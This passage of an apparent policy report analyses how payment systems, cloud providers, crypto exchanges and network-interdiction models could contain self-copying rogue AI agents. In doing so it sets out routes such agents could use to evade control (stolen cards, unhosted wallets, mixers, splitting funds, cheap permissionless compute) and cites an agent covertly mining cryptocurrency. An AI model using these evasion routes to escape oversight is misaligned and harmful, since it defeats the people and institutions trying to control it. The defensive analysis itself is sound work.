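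Strict checks would also turn away far more legitimate customers than agents. Suppose a provider gets a million applications a year, 100 of them from agents, and its check refuses 90% of the agents and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else. It would stop 90 agents and turn away about 10,000 legitimate customers. Many of those customers would lack a card, a permanent address or documents that the provider recognizes. Applying the full check only to customers who want GPUs would considerably reduce the number of customers wrongly refused.

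Small providers would find the cost harder to bear. Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition because it covers only the largest providers and customers. That reasoning would not apply to a scheme that covered every GPU rental. They also warn that customers may move to countries with looser rules unless governments act together. Agents could move too, and they would have no office or staff to relocate.

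Closing a provider is the most drastic form of hardening, and other customers would bear most of the damage. In Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, Greg Clark of the technology firm GDT warns customers not to assume they could replace lost capacity, because demand for AI computing exceeds supply. Other experts in the article expect less disruption if a neocloud goes bankrupt, since a new owner would keep its machines running. Closing a provider to stop agents would be worse for customers than a bankruptcy, because the machines would have to stop.

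An outage at Amazon in October 2025 gives an idea of how much disruption shutting down a cloud region could cause. A fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases, in a single region in Virginia, disrupted services such as Snapchat, Signal and Venmo. Amazon needed about 15 hours to restore normal operation, even though its engineers were working as fast as they could. A deliberate shutdown could last longer, because it would have to continue until someone had found and removed every copy of the agents, and hospitals or payment systems might depend on the same machines. Suspending accounts or isolating part of a data center would do much less harm, but would work only if the agents hadn't taken over the systems used to do it.

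If copies had already spread to many providers and countries, shutting down one provider wouldn't stop them. In November 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND assessed three global responses to an AI system that had escaped control: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI programs that would hunt down the rogue one. He concluded that the existing technical options might not be effective. The first two would also do enormous damage to everyone else. Cutting a machine off from the internet leaves its files in place, so a copy could start again once the connection returned.

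## Card networks and payment processors

A cloud provider can block an agent only from its own machines. A card network sets rules for every business that accepts its cards, so its refusal could in principle apply to the agent at every provider that takes those cards. Whether it would depends on how card payments work and whether the agent is buying or selling.

### How a card payment works

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how a Visa or Mastercard payment passes from buyer to seller. The merchant sends the card number and the price to its acquiring bank, which receives money on the merchant's behalf. That bank uses the card network to ask the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card, to authorize the payment. The issuing bank considers the amount, the customer's available money, the merchant's bank and country, and a code for the merchant's line of business.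 If it approves the payment, it sets the money aside, and the banks transfer it later, typically within about a day. Many banks hire a payment processor to handle the transactions, and some processors sign up merchants themselves.

Each of these firms can refuse something different:

| Firm | Role | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bank | Gives the buyer a card | A payment, or further use of the card |
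| Card network | Connects the banks and sets the rules | A bank or processor that breaks the rules |
| Acquiring bank | Receives money for the merchant | The merchant |
| Processor | Handles payments for banks or merchants | The merchant |
| Merchant | Sells the product | The order |

Chargebacks give acquiring banks a reason to refuse risky merchants. A cardholder can dispute a payment many months later, and if the dispute succeeds, the merchant must return the money and pay a fee. If the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank bears the loss. Acquiring banks therefore charge risky merchants more. In 2012 an ordinary shop might have paid less than 2% of its revenue in fees and a high-risk online seller 10% or more. The bank commonly held back another 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes and fines. Card networks can also fine an acquiring bank whose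 merchants break the rules, and ultimately bar the bank from offering merchant accounts.

The same incentive applies to a firm that rents out GPUs. Suppose it spends $80 to supply $100 of computing. If the customer uses a stolen card, the firm loses the $80 and needs four good sales to recover it. Even without the fee, it does better to refuse any customer who is more than 20% likely to be using a stolen card.

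### Tracing spam to its banks

The best evidence that payment can be a chokepoint comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites with automated browsers, and picked out those that sold pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or software. These sites used 69,002 domain names but belonged to only 45 sales programs. The programs took payments and arranged delivery, while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission.

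The researchers tried to buy from the major programs 120 times, and 76 of the payments were authorized. They used a new prepaid Visa card each time. The card issuer gave them the transaction records, which identified each merchant's bank. Only 13 banks appeared in the records. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam.

That 95% is a share of spam messages, not sales, so a program that sent a lot of spam but sold little would still count heavily. The figure is also based on the assumption that all of a program's sites used the same bank, which was true for nearly all of the sites the researchers bought from.

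Concentration alone did not make the banks a chokepoint. Almost 40% of the advertised domain names came from one Russian registrar, NauNet, but a spammer could buy a new name elsewhere for as little as $1 and have it working within minutes. Servers were also easy to replace, starting at $30 a month, and hacked computers cost even less.

Getting a new merchant account took much longer, days or weeks, because the seller had to satisfy a bank, a card network and usually a processor. Some processors let merchants use accounts the processor already held, but Levchenko and colleagues found none that would do so in under five days. A seller whose bank closed its account could also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars that the bank had held back. Few banks would knowingly take such sellers. The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many programs changed banks, but they saw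 only one bank they had not seen before.

"Click Trajectories" proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain online payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could use test purchases to update the list of those banks faster than sellers could find new ones. The plan wouldn't need the cooperation of a bank in Azerbaijan, where selling the goods might be legal.

### What happened when banks closed accounts

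McCoy and colleagues tested a different kind of intervention. From November 2011, brand owners bought counterfeit goods from these programs and complained to the card networks, which identified the acquiring bank and told it to act or face fines. The researchers made 429 successful purchases of their own from 40 programs over two years, through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, so they could see what happened to each account afterwards.

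All but a few of the accounts that drew a complaint went out of use within 30 days of it. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from the same program, for accounts that went out of use with and without a complaint.

| Next purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
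| Through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further success | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints mainly forced sellers to change banks. Overall, after an account with complaints went out of use, purchases stopped succeeding in 21% of cases, barely more than the 18% for other accounts. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of complaints, because the other accounts had also gone out of use, perhaps after too many chargebacks. Changing banks was also expensive, and in many cases a program probably lost over $1 million held back by its old bank.

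One pharmacy program, PharmCash, had accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia. After complaints in November 2011, it stopped using both accounts and opened a new one at each bank. More complaints ended those too, and it moved to two Chinese banks.

The campaign against counterfeit software did much better. Six closures out of 16 are too few to prove much, but messages among the sellers support the result. One program told its partners that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of a large software maker, which had targeted every program and pursued each new account. Even banks that specialized in risky merchants therefore had little reason to accept these programs. Two programs kept their banks by dropping that company's products, which worked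 because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it.

Pharmacy sellers found other ways around the rules. In 2010 about 90% of their transactions carried the correct business code. After Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies in 2011, the share with false codes, such as those for cosmetics or groceries, rose to nearly 70% by mid-2012. Some sellers also demanded identity documents from customers to keep out investigators. This put off real buyers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders still went through.

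Most sellers couldn't easily stop taking cards. At one large online pharmacy, cards had brought in over 95% of revenue. Some programs tried Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin after losing their accounts, but had little success because customers wanted a familiar way to pay. In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) found that payment pressure also limited what services that flood websites with traffic for a fee could do, and made it riskier for them to accept payments.

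### When the agent is the buyer

An AI agent renting a machine needs only a card that an issuing bank will approve, whereas a spam seller needs a merchant account. Thousands of banks issue cards, and losing a card is a far smaller setback for an agent than losing a merchant account is for a seller.

Agents are also harder to trace through payments than spam sellers are. Investigators could find a spam seller's bank by placing an order for a few tens of dollars, but an agent that only buys sells nothing they could order. They would first have to detect a running copy of the agent and then ask its compute provider who had paid.

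How much chargebacks help depends on whose money the agent is spending:

- With a stolen card, the provider risks a chargeback and has a good reason to screen the customer. But the cardholder may not notice the payment for weeks, long after the agent has made its copy.
- If someone willingly lends the agent a card, nobody disputes the payment. The provider gets its money and has no financial reason to object.
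- With a stolen cloud account, the agent makes no card payment at all, and the real customer may notice only when the bill arrives.

Card payment is therefore not a chokepoint for an agent that rents machines, although screening for stolen cards would still make some attempts fail.

Card networks might have more influence over the firms that rent out GPUs. In 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk merchants and required a bank to have $100 million in equity capital before signing up new high-risk merchants. A network could similarly make identity checks a condition of accepting cards for GPU rentals. This would reach many small providers at once, leaving agents fewer easy alternatives. But renting out GPUs is legal, unlike selling counterfeit drugs, and the rule would burden every honest provider. The rule also wouldn't cover markets that take only cryptocurrency.

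An agent that has to earn the money to rent its compute is also a seller, so the evidence from spam applies to it more directly. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software can't simply become a party to a regulated financial transaction. Someone has to open an account and pass identity and money-laundering checks. The agent could avoid opening a merchant account by working through a freelance website, but the website would still have to pay it somehow.

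The terms of a high-risk account could stop a poor agent from growing. At 2012 rates, an agent that earned $200 a week would pay $20 in fees and have another $20 held back. The remaining $160 wouldn't cover a week's rent for an A100, which is about $170 at the lowest price. An agent with higher earnings could absorb these costs, and one whose customers pay in cryptocurrency would avoid them. Spam sellers' customers wouldn't switch to Bitcoin in 2012, but businesses that buy services from software may be more willing.

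### Payment credentials for agents

Payment companies have begun to build systems that let agents pay without pretending to be their users. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025 (Mastercard, 2025). An agent must be registered and verified before it can pay, and the user decides what it may buy. The agent then pays with a token, which replaces the card number and marks the payment as coming from an agent. Because the token stands for a bank-issued card, the payment remains tied to a customer whom the bank should already have identified.

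In October 2025, Mastercard added a way for shops to recognize registered agents. A registered agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*). The company that carries the shop's web traffic checks the signature and can block agents that the shop doesn't trust. The agent then enters its token into the ordinary card fields at checkout. Shops can also receive the contents of the order, its spending limit and the period during which the permission is valid. A later addition, Verifiable Intent, creates a cryptographic record that every party can consult in a dispute (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*).

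Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on proving what the user wanted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes the protocol's two signed records, a first that contains the user's general instruction and a second that approves a particular purchase. For a task the user has authorized in advance, the agent can create the second record itself if the purchase meets the conditions in the first. Digital credentials can tie both records to the user's identity.

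Know Your Agent schemes extend customer identity checks to AI agents. One, KYAPay, combines verified identity details and payment information in a single token, so an agent can sign up with a new service and pay it in one step. That would make it easier for an agent refused by one provider to move to another. But each provider would see a verified identity, which would make shared lists of suspended customers more useful.

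These controls don't ensure that a purchase is harmless, since an agent could stay within its spending limit and still rent a machine to run an unauthorized copy of itself. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists misuse under valid authorization among the main unsolved problems of agent payments.

They also consider Agent Pay poorly suited to agents that make many small payments, because each payment needs separate authorization. In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) launched a service for such payments with more than 30 partners, including Stripe and Coinbase. Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* describes how a business sets a spending limit once and funds it from a card, a credit line or a wallet of stablecoins (cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency). The agent then pays with vouchers, which sellers collect and submit in batches. The limit caps the agent's spending, but batching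 probably gives the bank fewer chances to stop a suspicious payment before the agent has received the service.

Canceling an agent's authority is harder than granting it. Fourez describes spending limits and expiry dates but no procedure for withdrawing an agent's registration. South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem, especially when agents pass part of their authority to other agents. Some tokens let an agent pass on authority without contacting the issuer. If the user then cancels the first agent's access, there may be no immediate way to cancel the tokens it has passed on.

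One proposed remedy is for services to send each other cancellation notices. Another is to issue credentials that work only a fixed number of times, which limits the damage if a notice arrives late. South also recommends deleting a compromised agent's registration, because the registration could otherwise be reused. Even immediate cancellation would stop only new payments. A copy of the agent could keep running on a rented machine until its prepaid time ran out, and might find another way to pay before then.

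### Agents that never enroll

All these systems depend on the agent, or the person behind it, choosing to take part. Someone who released a self-copying agent on purpose would have little reason to register it, and an agent that had escaped from its developer could use stolen card details instead.

Shops can block software that identifies itself as an unregistered agent, but not every agent identifies itself. Some use a web browser as a person would, clicking buttons and filling in forms. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish their actions from the user's. Refusing every visitor without a signature would also block human customers, who don't have one.

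A GPU rental firm could be stricter than an ordinary shop and accept only people who have passed an identity check and registered agents with an identified owner. This would block agents that pose as human customers, unless they use a stolen or borrowed identity or account.

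## Cryptocurrency exchanges and on-ramps as the remaining payment chokepoint

An AI agent that can't get a card or register with a payment company could pay in cryptocurrency instead. It has no legal identity, so it can't easily open a bank account, but it can hold cryptocurrency without anyone's permission. Most sellers want ordinary money, though, and in many countries the businesses that convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money must check who their customers are. How much these identity checks hold back a population of agents depends on how often the agents need to convert.

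### Wallets, stablecoins and exchanges

A blockchain is a public record of payments that many computers keep jointly. It assigns each sum of cryptocurrency to an address, and anyone with the secret key to that address can spend the money. A wallet is a program or device that stores such keys. With a hosted wallet, a company keeps the keys and can refuse a payment. Software can create an unhosted wallet, whose owner keeps the keys, in under a second without giving a name, so every copy of an agent could have its own.

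Many cryptocurrencies fluctuate too much in price to be convenient for paying rent. Stablecoins avoid most of this problem because their issuers hold reserves of ordinary money and similar assets to keep each token at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. By mid-2025, more than 250 stablecoins worth over $300 billion were in circulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Financial Action Task Force released report on regulatory recommendations for stablecoins* (2026).

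An exchange is a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money or for other cryptocurrency. It acts as an on-ramp when customers deposit ordinary money and as an off-ramp when they withdraw it. Some brokers and cash machines do the same.

Regulators concentrate on exchanges and on-ramps because blockchain payments, unlike ordinary ones, don't pass through a bank, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025). Banks can identify customers, stop payments and freeze accounts, and governments apply similar controls where cryptocurrency enters or leaves the ordinary financial system.

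### When an agent has to use an exchange

An agent could avoid exchanges entirely, depend on them for every payment, or need one only at the start:

| How the agent gets and spends money | Does it need an exchange? | Who faces the identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Earns cryptocurrency and rents from a seller that accepts it | No | The seller, when it converts its income |
| Earns cryptocurrency and rents from a seller that takes only cards | Yes, as an off-ramp | The agent, or someone who converts the money for it |
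| Starts with ordinary money and rents with cryptocurrency | Yes, as an on-ramp, perhaps only once | Whoever provides the first money |

An agent might earn cryptocurrency by writing articles for customers who pay in stablecoins, or by mining, which means doing the computing that keeps a blockchain running in return for coins. Marino and Juels mention an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Another agent, Truth Terminal, promoted a meme coin until its holdings were worth over $1 million. At $170 a week for an A100, $1 million would pay for about 110 copies for a year, if the agent could sell the coins without driving down their price.

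If the seller of computing accepts cryptocurrency, the agent doesn't need to use an exchange to pay it. The seller probably does use one, because it has to pay for electricity in ordinary money. But the exchange will see a legitimate business with income from renting out GPUs, and it won't know who rented them. It could refuse to serve sellers that don't identify their own customers, much as acquiring banks refuse risky merchants, but it would first have to find out which of its customers rent out computing.

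The chokepoint argument is strongest when the seller takes only cards. The agent then needs an exchange account in somebody's name, or a person to convert the money for it. This adds cost and risk, but one account can serve many copies. A withdrawal of $10,000 would pay a week's rent for 58 copies.

Someone who released an agent on purpose could instead buy $1,000 of stablecoins under their own name and send them to the agent's wallet. The exchange would see a customer moving their own money. If the agent then earned enough cryptocurrency to pay its rent, it would never need the exchange again.

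The effect of a stricter check therefore depends on when it happens. A stricter check at an off-ramp can lower the reproduction number R if every new copy depends on an off-ramp. If only the person who releases the first agent uses an on-ramp, a stricter check there may reduce the number of releases, but it has no effect on R once a population of agents can cover its own costs.

### Identity checks and the Travel Rule

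The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended them to cryptocurrency businesses in 2018 and 2019. Under the standards, exchanges and companies that host wallets should have a license or registration, identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Countries have to write the standards into their own law before they bind businesses. In a survey by FATF (2026), 95 of 130 jurisdictions had a licensing law in force, and 77 of those 95 reported inspecting cryptocurrency businesses. FATF treats such answers with some caution because some countries reported inspections but no licensed businesses.

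The Travel Rule also requires the sending business to pass on information about the sender and recipient with the payment. By 2026, 91 of 109 jurisdictions had passed laws applying it to cryptocurrency, compared with 85 of 117 a year earlier. But 55 of the 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action on it.

The European Union has applied the Travel Rule to cryptocurrency transfers of any size since December 2024. Businesses there must also check whether a customer controls an unhosted wallet before sending more than €1,000 to it. In the United States, the Travel Rule applies from $3,000. A week's rent for one A100 is far below both amounts, so small transfers to an agent's wallet could avoid the checks tied to those thresholds. The exchange would still have identified the customer who sent them.

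Payments from one unhosted wallet to another involve no regulated business, so the identity checks and the Travel Rule don't apply. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such payments, 58 rated it high. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect data on these payments, and FATF could not reliably estimate how common they are because different companies' figures varied too much.

US law leaves the same gap. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes 2013 guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime office, which treats businesses that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. An agent that pays for computing from its own wallet resembles a user.

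Criminals can also choose a business with weak checks, perhaps one based abroad. Programs on a blockchain can swap one cryptocurrency for another without any company taking the order. Only four jurisdictions require such arrangements to be licensed or registered, and just two have licensed or registered any. These programs don't pay out ordinary money, so they can't replace an off-ramp, but an agent could use them to get the coin a seller accepts.

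Identity checks have so far been an obstacle for AI agents. Allen and colleagues note that the early-2025 models in the RepliBench tests struggled with identity verification in particular. FATF warns that criminals already use AI to create false profiles and deepfake video interviews for recruitment scams. Similar tools might help an agent pass a remote identity check.

### Freezing stablecoins

Stablecoin issuers can often freeze the tokens at an address. This works even for unhosted wallets, so it can cut off an agent's access to its money even if the agent never uses an exchange. Circle and Tether, which issue two of the main dollar stablecoins, freeze tokens when governments ask them to enforce sanctions. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 will require issuers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order. The act takes effect by January 2027.

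Stablecoin issuers' power to freeze wallets could reach most criminal money on blockchains. Stablecoins accounted for 84% of illicit transaction volume, according to *FATF targets stablecoin wallets* (Poddar, 2026). But illicit activity was less than 1% of all cryptocurrency volume, and a wallet that pays $170 a week for a GPU would not stand out, so an issuer has to be told which wallets to freeze.

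FATF describes a case that shows both the use and the limits of freezing. An issuer froze over $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial group, which had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. The group then launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. FATF considers this a direct response. Such a coin would be useful to an AI agent only if a seller of computing accepted it or the agent could swap it for one the seller did accept. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but its price is less predictable than a dollar stablecoin's.

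Thieves can often move money before anyone freezes it. In 2025, North Korea stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Investigators had recovered only 3.8% of it, about $55 million, by the time of FATF's update that year, according to the compliance firm Comsure's summary of the update.

Freezing also works less well when many wallets hold small amounts. Suppose 100 copies of an agent have $170 each. If they share a wallet, one freeze locks all $17,000. If each copy has its own wallet, a defender has to find all 100, and each freeze stops at most one copy from paying next week's rent.

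### Following payments and imposing sanctions

Blockchain tracing could help find those wallets. The blockchain records payments publicly and permanently, so if an agent sends each new copy some starting money, the record shows which agent funded which copy. A defender who found one copy could trace its money back to the agent that funded it, much as contact tracers follow an infection back to a hub, and then forward to other copies. Payments to compute sellers would show where these copies rented machines.

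To break the trail, an agent could use a mixer, a service that pools coins from many users and pays them out to new addresses. It could also move money between blockchains or find a separate source of income for new copies. Even a complete trail leads only to addresses, and investigators usually need records from an exchange or seller to learn which person or machine is behind one. FATF advises exchanges to detect suspicious payments with tracing tools and to examine transfers from risky unhosted wallets more closely.

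Sanctions also use the results of tracing. The US Treasury can forbid Americans to deal with a person or company and publish its known wallet addresses, which exchanges then block. This can badly hurt a business that needs American customers or banks. But an agent could abandon a listed address and create another within a second, although moving money out of the old one would leave a trail.

It is also unclear whom the government would sanction if an agent had no owner. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the programs that nobody could change, because those programs were not anyone's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands have also pursued people behind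 Tornado Cash, on the theory that they ran a business. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator would be if an autonomous agent funded and ran such a service.

### The closure of Garantex

Exchanges have owners, servers and bank connections, so they are easier targets for governments than unhosted wallets. Garantex, an exchange run from Moscow, had processed at least $96 billion in transactions since April 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*.

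When the Treasury sanctioned Garantex in April 2022, investigators had traced over $100 million in transactions to criminals and online drug markets, according to the news site The Record. That is about 0.1% of the $96 billion, but it counts only payments that investigators could trace. Garantex stayed open for almost three more years. The Justice Department, quoted in WorldECR (2025), alleges that Garantex moved its working funds to new addresses every day so that American exchanges would not recognize them.

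On March 6, 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized the web domains and servers of the Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex. They also froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). *Sanctioned Russian Crypto Exchange Garantex Seized, Operators Charged With Money Laundering* (2025) puts the amount at nearly $28 million and credits Tether with helping to freeze it. Either amount is less than Garantex processed in an average day, which had been about $44 million since April 2019.

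The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) charged two of the exchange's administrators, Aleksej Besciokov and Aleksandr Mira Serda, with conspiring to launder money. It also charged Besciokov with violating sanctions and running an unlicensed money business. Indian police reportedly arrested him soon afterwards.

Garantex moved its customers and funds to a new exchange called Grinex. On August 14, 2025, about five months after the seizure, the Treasury sanctioned Grinex and renewed its sanctions on Garantex. It also acted against three Garantex executives and six associated companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan, according to its announcement in Cryptocraft's *Treasury Sanctions Cryptocurrency Exchange and Network Enabling Sanctions Evasion and Cyber Criminals*. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial crime, says in The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency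 exchange Garantex* that Garantex was still supporting cybercrime and sanctions evasion through Grinex.

Garantex lost its servers and some of its money in the seizure, but its customers soon had somewhere else to go. Governments can therefore close an off-ramp much more easily than they can remove the service it provides. Even so, an exchange like Garantex might not be much help to an agent that needs to pay by card. Garantex had ties to sanctioned Russian banks, and money from those banks wouldn't easily buy computing from an American provider.

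### Could an agent with a wallet become unstoppable?

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency would make harmful agents harder to stop in three ways, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. An agent that avoids the on-ramps and off-ramps can keep making payments that no bank can block or reverse. Investigators may not be able to link those payments to a particular agent, or even tell that an agent made them.

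Automaticity comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out when set conditions are met. A supplier can rely on the contract to pay without trusting the customer. This could help an agent hire criminals or buy computing from honest sellers who don't know their customer is an agent. In Marino and Juels' main example, an agent told to increase its holdings sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which might keep attracting victims even after someone shuts the agent down.

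Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents." Someone might build one deliberately, or an agent that provides a service might escape and copy itself. Allen and colleagues worry most about agents that run on decentralized networks, where no single company could intervene. In August 2026, they still considered current models unable to copy themselves onto outside machines, based on the RepliBench tests. In more recent experiments, agents have copied themselves onto machines they broke into, but breaking in doesn't require them to prove their identity to a seller.

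Both papers also give reasons to doubt that a wallet makes an agent unstoppable. Allen and colleagues say a wallet lets an agent make payments automatically, as ordinary payment systems also can, but the agent still depends on models and machines that their operators can switch off. Marino and Juels acknowledge that identity checks, public payment records and stablecoin freezes would reduce the harms they describe. They also accept that better safety training might make the risk smaller than they fear, and that critics could see these harms as familiar cryptocurrency crimes committed by agents instead of people. They reply that agents can act on a much larger scale than people and may pursue goals their developers never intended.

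Proposed safeguards include limits on how much agents can spend, wallets that require a human signature, and off switches for smart contracts that agents create. These would help with an agent whose developer wants to control it. A proposal that stablecoin issuers require human approval of unusual payments is more relevant to other agents, because it doesn't depend on the developer. But a small weekly rent payment may never count as unusual.

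### Payments that check themselves

Stablecoins could also make agents' payments easier to supervise. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) proposes building legal checks into the payment itself. See and Tan work for Singapore's central bank and its technology and media regulator, but write in a personal capacity. They argue that agents need to make frequent payments at any hour and across borders, which stablecoins allow. Checking each payment by hand would remove most of that advantage.

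In this system, the buyer's agent signs a payment and a separate compliance agent submits it to a program on a blockchain. The program checks the payment against sanctions rules and limits on money of unknown origin. A payment that passes goes through at once, and the blockchain keeps a record of the checks. A payment above the limit has to wait, but the compliance agent can suggest paying part of it immediately and holding the rest until the buyer proves where the money came from.

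See and Tan demonstrated one payment that passed and one that had to wait. They don't report how well the system would resist deception. An agent could try to keep each payment below the limit, and the checks don't consider what it is buying. The checks also cover only payments that go through the program, so an unauthorized agent can bypass them if a seller also accepts direct transfers.

Easier stablecoin payments could also weaken the on-ramp chokepoint. A standard called x402 lets a website charge an agent in stablecoins when it requests a service. If GPU rental firms adopted x402 to serve legitimate agents but didn't check who was paying, an agent that had never used an exchange could rent from more of them. Regulated stablecoins would help a defender only if sellers also required identity checks or issuers could quickly find and freeze the agent's wallets.

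### Sellers that ask no questions

On-ramps and off-ramps are a chokepoint only while agents can't use cryptocurrency to buy useful computing from sellers that don't check who is buying. A small population of agents may already be able to do this, because permissionless compute markets exist and one A100 is enough to run a copy. Allen and colleagues report that a GPU on a decentralized network can cost substantially less than one from a comparable cloud provider. They expect small jobs, such as running a model, to be cheaper there, although nobody has compared the costs systematically.

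Exchange checks could still limit the population's size. Suppose the sellers that accept cryptocurrency without asking questions have 500 suitable GPUs. The first 500 copies could rent them without an off-ramp, but further copies would need sellers that take cards, so they would have to convert their earnings to ordinary currency. Stricter exchanges might therefore stop growth at about 500 copies. To lower that limit, a defender could pressure the exchanges where the sellers that accept cryptocurrency convert their income.

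## Interdiction games against an opponent who reroutes

The immunization results assume that the network's connections don't change, so an infection blocked at a protected hub doesn't seek another route. But an army that loses a bridge looks for another way across, and an AI agent that loses its supplier might also look for an alternative. Operations researchers study such situations as network interdiction. A defender with a limited budget blocks some routes or makes them harder to use, and the opponent then takes the best route available. The defender has to judge each plan by the opponent's best response, and closing the busiest route may achieve very little.

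### Limiting how much gets through

In one standard version, the opponent wants to move as much as possible from a source s to a destination t. Wood analysed it in *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993). Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, define it on a network where each edge k has a direction, a capacity u_k and a closing cost r_k. The defender sets x_k to 1 for each edge it closes and to 0 for the others, within a total budget B. The opponent then chooses the flow y_k along each edge:

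min over x, max over y: total flow from s to t

with Σ r_k x_k ≤ B and 0 ≤ y_k ≤ u_k(1 − x_k)

At every node between s and t, the flow out must equal the flow in. For a population of AI agents, the flow could be the number of new copies per week, and the edges could be steps such as paying for a machine and renting it.

Suppose each new copy of an agent needs a payment service and a machine. In this invented example, two payment services can each handle 50 copies a week, and three compute suppliers can start 60, 20 and 20 copies a week. Either payment service works with any supplier. A defender who can close only one firm should choose the largest compute supplier, because that cuts new copies from 100 a week to 40, while closing a payment service would cut them only to 50.

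A defender who can close two suppliers should choose both payment services, which stops the flow. A defender who had already closed the largest compute supplier could only reduce the flow to 20 with a second closure. Picking the best single target each time can therefore produce a poor overall plan.

### How a computer finds the best closures

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from s to t. By a theorem from the 1950s, the largest possible flow equals the total capacity of the smallest cut. The opponent's maximization can therefore be replaced by a search for a cut C:

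min over C, min over x: Σ u_k(1 − x_k), summed over the edges k in C

Both stages now minimize the same quantity, so a computer can treat them as one problem. The computer divides the nodes between the source's side and the destination's side. For each edge from the first side to the second, it either uses resources to close the edge or counts the edge's capacity as flow that still gets through.

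Stopping the flow completely at the lowest cost is easy, because it only requires a minimum cut with closing costs in place of capacities. Royset and Wood note that one of the earliest uses of the max-flow min-cut theorem was to work out how to cut rail traffic from the Soviet Union into eastern Europe. When the budget is too small to stop everything, Wood proved that the problem is strongly NP-complete, even if all edges cost the same to close, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large network. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) mentions one exception, a fast method by Wollmer for planar networks, which can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing.

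Royset and Wood's own method replaces the budget limit with a penalty v for each unit of budget used. Each edge in the cut then adds the smaller of its capacity u_k and the penalty for closing it, v r_k, where r_k is the budget needed to close it. Finding the best plan for a given v is an ordinary minimum-cut problem. In the example, if each closure uses one unit of budget, the method closes both payment services when v is below 40, the largest compute supplier when v is between 40 and 60, and nothing when v is above 60.

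In larger networks, some budgets may have no price that gives the best plan. The method fills these gaps by searching cuts close to the minimum, which made it 10 to 100 times faster in tests than using a standard solver for that step. It lists the lowest achievable flow for each budget, which helps a defender who doesn't yet know how much it can spend.

### Making the cheapest route more expensive

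Capacity matters once a population is large enough to strain its suppliers. The first few copies use hardly any, so whether they can multiply depends more on what the cheapest route costs. In the game that Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, analyse, the defender tries to make the opponent's shortest route as long as possible. Length can also stand for cost. If step k costs c_k and the defender can add d_k to it, the problem is

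max over x, min over routes P: Σ (c_k + d_k x_k), summed over the steps k in P

again with Σ r_k x_k ≤ B. A very large d_k represents a closure, and a smaller one a delay or a fee.

The two stages can be combined by giving each node i a number π_i, which represents the length of the shortest path to it from s. For an edge from i to j, π_j can be at most π_i plus the length of that edge, including whatever the defender adds. With π_s set to zero, the defender's best plan is the one that allows the largest π_t. This is a mixed-integer program, because the π values can be any number but each x_k must be 0 or 1. The 0-or-1 choices make it hard to solve, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 edges out of 100.

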